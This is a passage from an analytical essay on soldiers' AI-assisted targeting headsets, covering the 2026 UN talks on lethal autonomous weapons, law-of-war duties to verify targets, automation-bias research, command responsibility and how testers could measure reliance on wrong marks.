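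States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) does the detailed work.

Much of the argument has been about when people must exercise judgement. The chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS asked delegates whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows either answer. If control beforehand is enough, setting a confidence threshold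 could count as human judgement, even though the person who set it knew nothing about the particular target.

On 4 September 2026 the group agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a future instrument, including a requirement for human judgement and control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the July draft's provisions on testing in realistic and variable conditions and on making the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars.

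The ICRC's reason for wanting that limit also applies to infantry displays. A tank stays a military target all day, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Whether a man on a roof is a target can also change, because it depends on what he is doing at the time. Software that recognises shapes will classify the tank much more easily than the man.

Some delegations thought the final text was too weak. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on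 Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate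 mandate.

### Why a helmet that only advises may fall outside

The September text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Humans intervene when the squad leader decides to shoot at the rooftop and a soldier pulls the trigger, so the description does not cover the headset and the rifle, even if both people gave the decision little thought.

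In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the wording might mean some headsets count after all. Earlier drafts counted only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this. In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the program that confirms it and the weapon that attacks it may differ from one hour to the next.

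Suppose an armed drone that can choose its own targets joins the squad's network. On Sari's reading, the helmet camera that detected the rooftop figure might become part of an autonomous weapon just because it can send data to the drone. The helmet might then need a legal review under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. Article 36 of the treaty obliges states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. If the drone left the network, the helmet would no longer fit the description. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the delegates intended this. An army can hardly repeat the review every time a drone connects, so it would have to review the helmet for the most dangerous network it might join.

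| Standard | Legal force | Does it cover a headset that only marks, reports or recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal US policy | Only if the headset counts as part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Internal British policy | Yes |
| ICRC position on decision support | None | Yes |
| UN expert group's elements (2026) | None so far | Not alone, but perhaps when it can feed an autonomous weapon |
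| General law of war | Binding | It governs the attack, whatever equipment the soldier uses |

The mismatch is clearest for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 version of the UN text that called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This bias affects people who act on a machine's output, but the text concerned weapons that attack without a person's intervention. The bias could affect the officer who decides to launch such a weapon, but it matters at least as much for a soldier reading a display, whom the text leaves out. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems can stay aware of automation bias, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

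Governments have a reasonable case for drawing the line where they did. Everything a soldier carries influences his decisions, so a treaty on influence would have to cover even binoculars and weather reports. Slow reviews could also delay equipment that would have shown a squad the civilians in a house. A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems by covering only software that marks people as possible targets or recommends force. The talks may not produce such a rule, since some of the states that would have to agree don't want binding rules even for the weapons themselves. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons, which may be more likely to produce one.

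### The rooftop under the law of war

The law of war binds the squad, whatever category its equipment belongs to. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, but no other civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit harm to civilians, and call the attack off if they learn the target is a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

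Lawyers have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties reach. Switzerland originally accepted the main ones only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but later withdrew that reservation. A squad leader returning fire makes the decision himself, so it seems right that the duty to verify falls on him, as far as he can meet it in a few seconds.

The soldier needs some sign that this particular figure is hostile, such as a weapon, a muzzle flash or a shout from someone with a better view. The box isn't such a sign if the software has detected only a human shape, so he also has to know what the box means and what the software can't distinguish. He doesn't need to know how a neural network works.

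The time the soldier needs depends on what he has to check. Suppose he takes one second to bring his sight onto the roof, two to see what the figure is holding and one to decide. If the system shows its proposal for only three seconds, he can approve it but can't verify it. Taking four seconds to look may also get someone killed. If bullets are plainly coming from that roof, little more checking is feasible, and the law doesn't demand it. But the shots in the example came from "ahead", so the box may be on a different building from the shooter. In that case, four seconds of looking are probably feasible.

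Whether he can meet these duties through a filtered picture depends on what the filter removes. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. A network can therefore make the duty stricter. If a glance at the drone's video would show the man sweeping the roof, the squad leader should look, although a squad without a drone could not. But if the software classified the video as irrelevant and did not show it to him, the video was available to the army but not to him.

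Commanders must also refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To judge whether the suggested response, suppressing the rooftop, would break this rule, the squad leader needs to know who might be on the floor below. A display that marks possible gunmen but leaves out civilians helps the squad leader judge the military advantage but not the harm. A designer could include recent signs of civilians in the recommendation, or at least a warning that the software hasn't looked for any.

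These duties can also pass to someone less able to meet them through the contact report. If the company commander responds to it with mortar fire, he has decided on the attack and has to verify the target. "In contact" and a grid reference give him far too little information to do that, so he would have to call the squad first.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

If the squad fires and the figure turns out to be a resident with a broom, a distinction in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) helps to decide how far the squad leader is to blame. In weak automation bias, a person follows a cue, or the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when the squad leader orders fire at the box without looking at the figure. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to the evidence and follows the machine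 anyway, as when the squad leader looks, sees a broom and still trusts the box.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak kind as negligence, because he meant no harm but took less care than his role required. They regard the strong kind as deference, because he gives the machine's answer more authority than his own assessment. They argue that this deference undermines his autonomy and breaches a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. The difference could matter a lot in a military court, because a man who has seen the broom can't easily claim an honest mistake.

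It sounds unlikely that people would drop their own assessment for a system's, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. The study doesn't show how many of them had read the instruments first. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse.

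Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 estimates, about 7% of the total, as strong automation bias. A sceptic could reply that an expert who is unsure of his own estimate may reasonably prefer the AI's, and that the experiment didn't control for the experts' confidence. They answer that calibration depends on how well reliance matches the system's performance, not on the user's confidence. Their example is a loan officer who knows the software was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its rejection of such an applicant. Being unsure of his own view doesn't excuse him, because he knew of a specific reason to distrust the software in that case.

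The example is convincing, but it doesn't justify counting the 7% as bias, because nothing suggests that the pathologists had a comparable reason to distrust the AI in those 38 cases. Those cases differ from the 29 that turned out well only in their outcome, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance. An inquiry that judged soldiers this way would treat the same decision as bias if the man turned out to be holding a broom and as good teamwork if he was holding a rifle.

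A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues supports the strong kind better. Participants decided whether to cooperate with another player in a game of trust. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when encouraged by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Those who followed the AI advice acted against their own clear opinion, though no life was at stake.

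Jovchevski and colleagues also identify cases that fit neither kind. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right training could recognise it with reasonable effort. If the display hid it, or the workload was too heavy for the person to recognise it, the person wasn't biased. They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli targeting software. If reviewers had only seconds for each name, they argue, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, which moves the blame to whoever set the pace.

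By the same test, their example of the Patriot crews of 2003 looks doubtful. Those crews had noticed that some displays were wrong, but knowing that a display is unreliable isn't evidence that a particular track is a friendly jet. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no independent view of the aircraft.

Fear of blame can also make people defer to a machine they do not trust. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-scoring tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk. Similarly, a squad leader might fire at a figure the system has marked, despite doubting the mark, because he expects an inquiry if he ignores it and loses a soldier. He is still responsible for the shot, but retraining him would not help. His army would have to stop demanding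 more explanation for rejecting a mark than for accepting one.

### Commanders and the people who set thresholds

Many officers and lawyers would object that armies already know how to assign responsibility. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by their troops if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An officer who knowingly sends out a platoon with faulty rifle sights is responsible for doing so, and the same seems true of a faulty headset. New categories of blame might do harm, because soldiers could learn to blame the software. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), the draft that the UN expert group discussed in March 2026 similarly stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control".

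Command responsibility works well for a commander who ignored warnings, but much less well in the rooftop case. It is liability for a subordinate's crime, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If the squad leader honestly took the resident for a gunman, he probably committed no war crime, so there is no crime for his commander to answer for.

Defenders of the existing law can correctly reply that commanders have duties of their own, including precautions, and that a state must pay compensation when its forces break the law of war. But the duty to take precautions in an attack falls on the people who planned or decided on it, which may not include the colonel who accepted the headset a year earlier. And a reasonable mistake may not break the law, so the state may owe nothing. Stop Killer Robots argues that responsibility is meaningful only where someone has meaningful control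 over the weapon. The rooftop case supports that argument, because each person had a small part of the control and nobody had enough to have clearly done wrong.

The doctrine is harder to apply to the engineers who set thresholds. They often work for a contractor, so they are not the commander's subordinates, and the commander may not know that a threshold exists. Blaming them personally would often be unfair too, because an engineer may have asked how many false marks were acceptable and never received an answer.

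The best time for an army to require human approval of a system's settings is when it buys the system. In its description of an event at the 2026 talks, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls procurement the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. An army could require a named officer to approve each threshold that affects who gets a mark or when a report goes out, along with the expected error rates and the permitted use. If another unit later wanted to connect contact reports to artillery, someone would have to approve the setting again for that purpose. Britain's named senior officers for AI are a start, and none of this needs a treaty. The safeguard would fail if one officer had to approve 200 settings in an afternoon, because his approval would then involve as little judgement as a squad leader's one-second approval.

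### What a tester could measure

None of these standards sets a figure that a headset has to reach. Testers could supply some, beginning with how much a wrong mark changes what soldiers do:

effect of a wrong mark = P(fire | wrong mark) − P(fire | no mark)

Both probabilities refer to the same scene with the same harmless person in it. Suppose squads on an exercise fire at a resident in 4% of runs without a mark and in 16% of runs with a wrong mark. The wrong mark then accounts for 12 percentage points. About 95 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect this difference. In a battalion with 27 squads, that is three or four runs of each kind per squad. The unmarked runs would also show how well the squads manage with the system off. Testers should repeat the unmarked runs after some months of use, in case the soldiers' skills have faded.

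The override rate, the share of marks that soldiers reject, is easy to collect but misleading on its own. A company that rejects 10% of its marks may be rejecting mostly wrong ones or mostly correct ones, so a regulator would need separate rejection rates for wrong and correct marks.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to measure how often soldiers reject its wrong marks. If 2% of marks are wrong, a tester has to watch soldiers handle about 3,000 marks to see 60 errors. If soldiers rejected 48 of the 60, their true rejection rate would probably lie between 68% and 88%. Planting extra wrong marks would speed up the test, but soldiers who meet many errors become more watchful than they would be on a real patrol. Doubling the error rate to 4% would halve the number of marks needed and might be a fair compromise. Testers could plant wrong marks only in an exercise, because on a real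 patrol one might get someone shot.

Review time is useful mainly for identifying approvals that were too quick. Testers could first measure how long soldiers need to tell a rifle from a broom at 100 metres, in daylight and at night. If they need three seconds and half of a company's approvals take less than one, those approvals were too quick for the soldiers to have checked the object after the mark appeared. Some soldiers will have been watching the figure already, so the log should also record where the weapon or headset was pointing beforehand. Long reviews are weaker evidence, because a soldier can stare at the mark for ten seconds and learn nothing from it.

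The most neglected record is of what the system did not show. An ordinary log lists marks, alerts and responses, so an inquiry can reconstruct a wrong mark but not a missing one. A better log would also keep detections below the threshold, reports the software withheld, the settings in force and who approved them, and the age of each position on the map. The ICRC's support for traceability in autonomous weapons would be a natural basis for seeking it in headsets too.

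Such a log would take up little storage. Ten rejected detections a second at 100 bytes each come to 3.6 megabytes an hour. Adding a 10-kilobyte image to each would bring a 12-hour patrol to about 4.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card and doesn't have to be sent by radio. Security is a better reason for caution than storage, because an enemy who captured the card and broke its encryption would learn what the software tends to miss. Soldiers may also resent a record of everything they looked at, particularly if officers use it for discipline. The log would have no entry for a man the software never detected, so an inquiry into a missed gunman would still need the original video.
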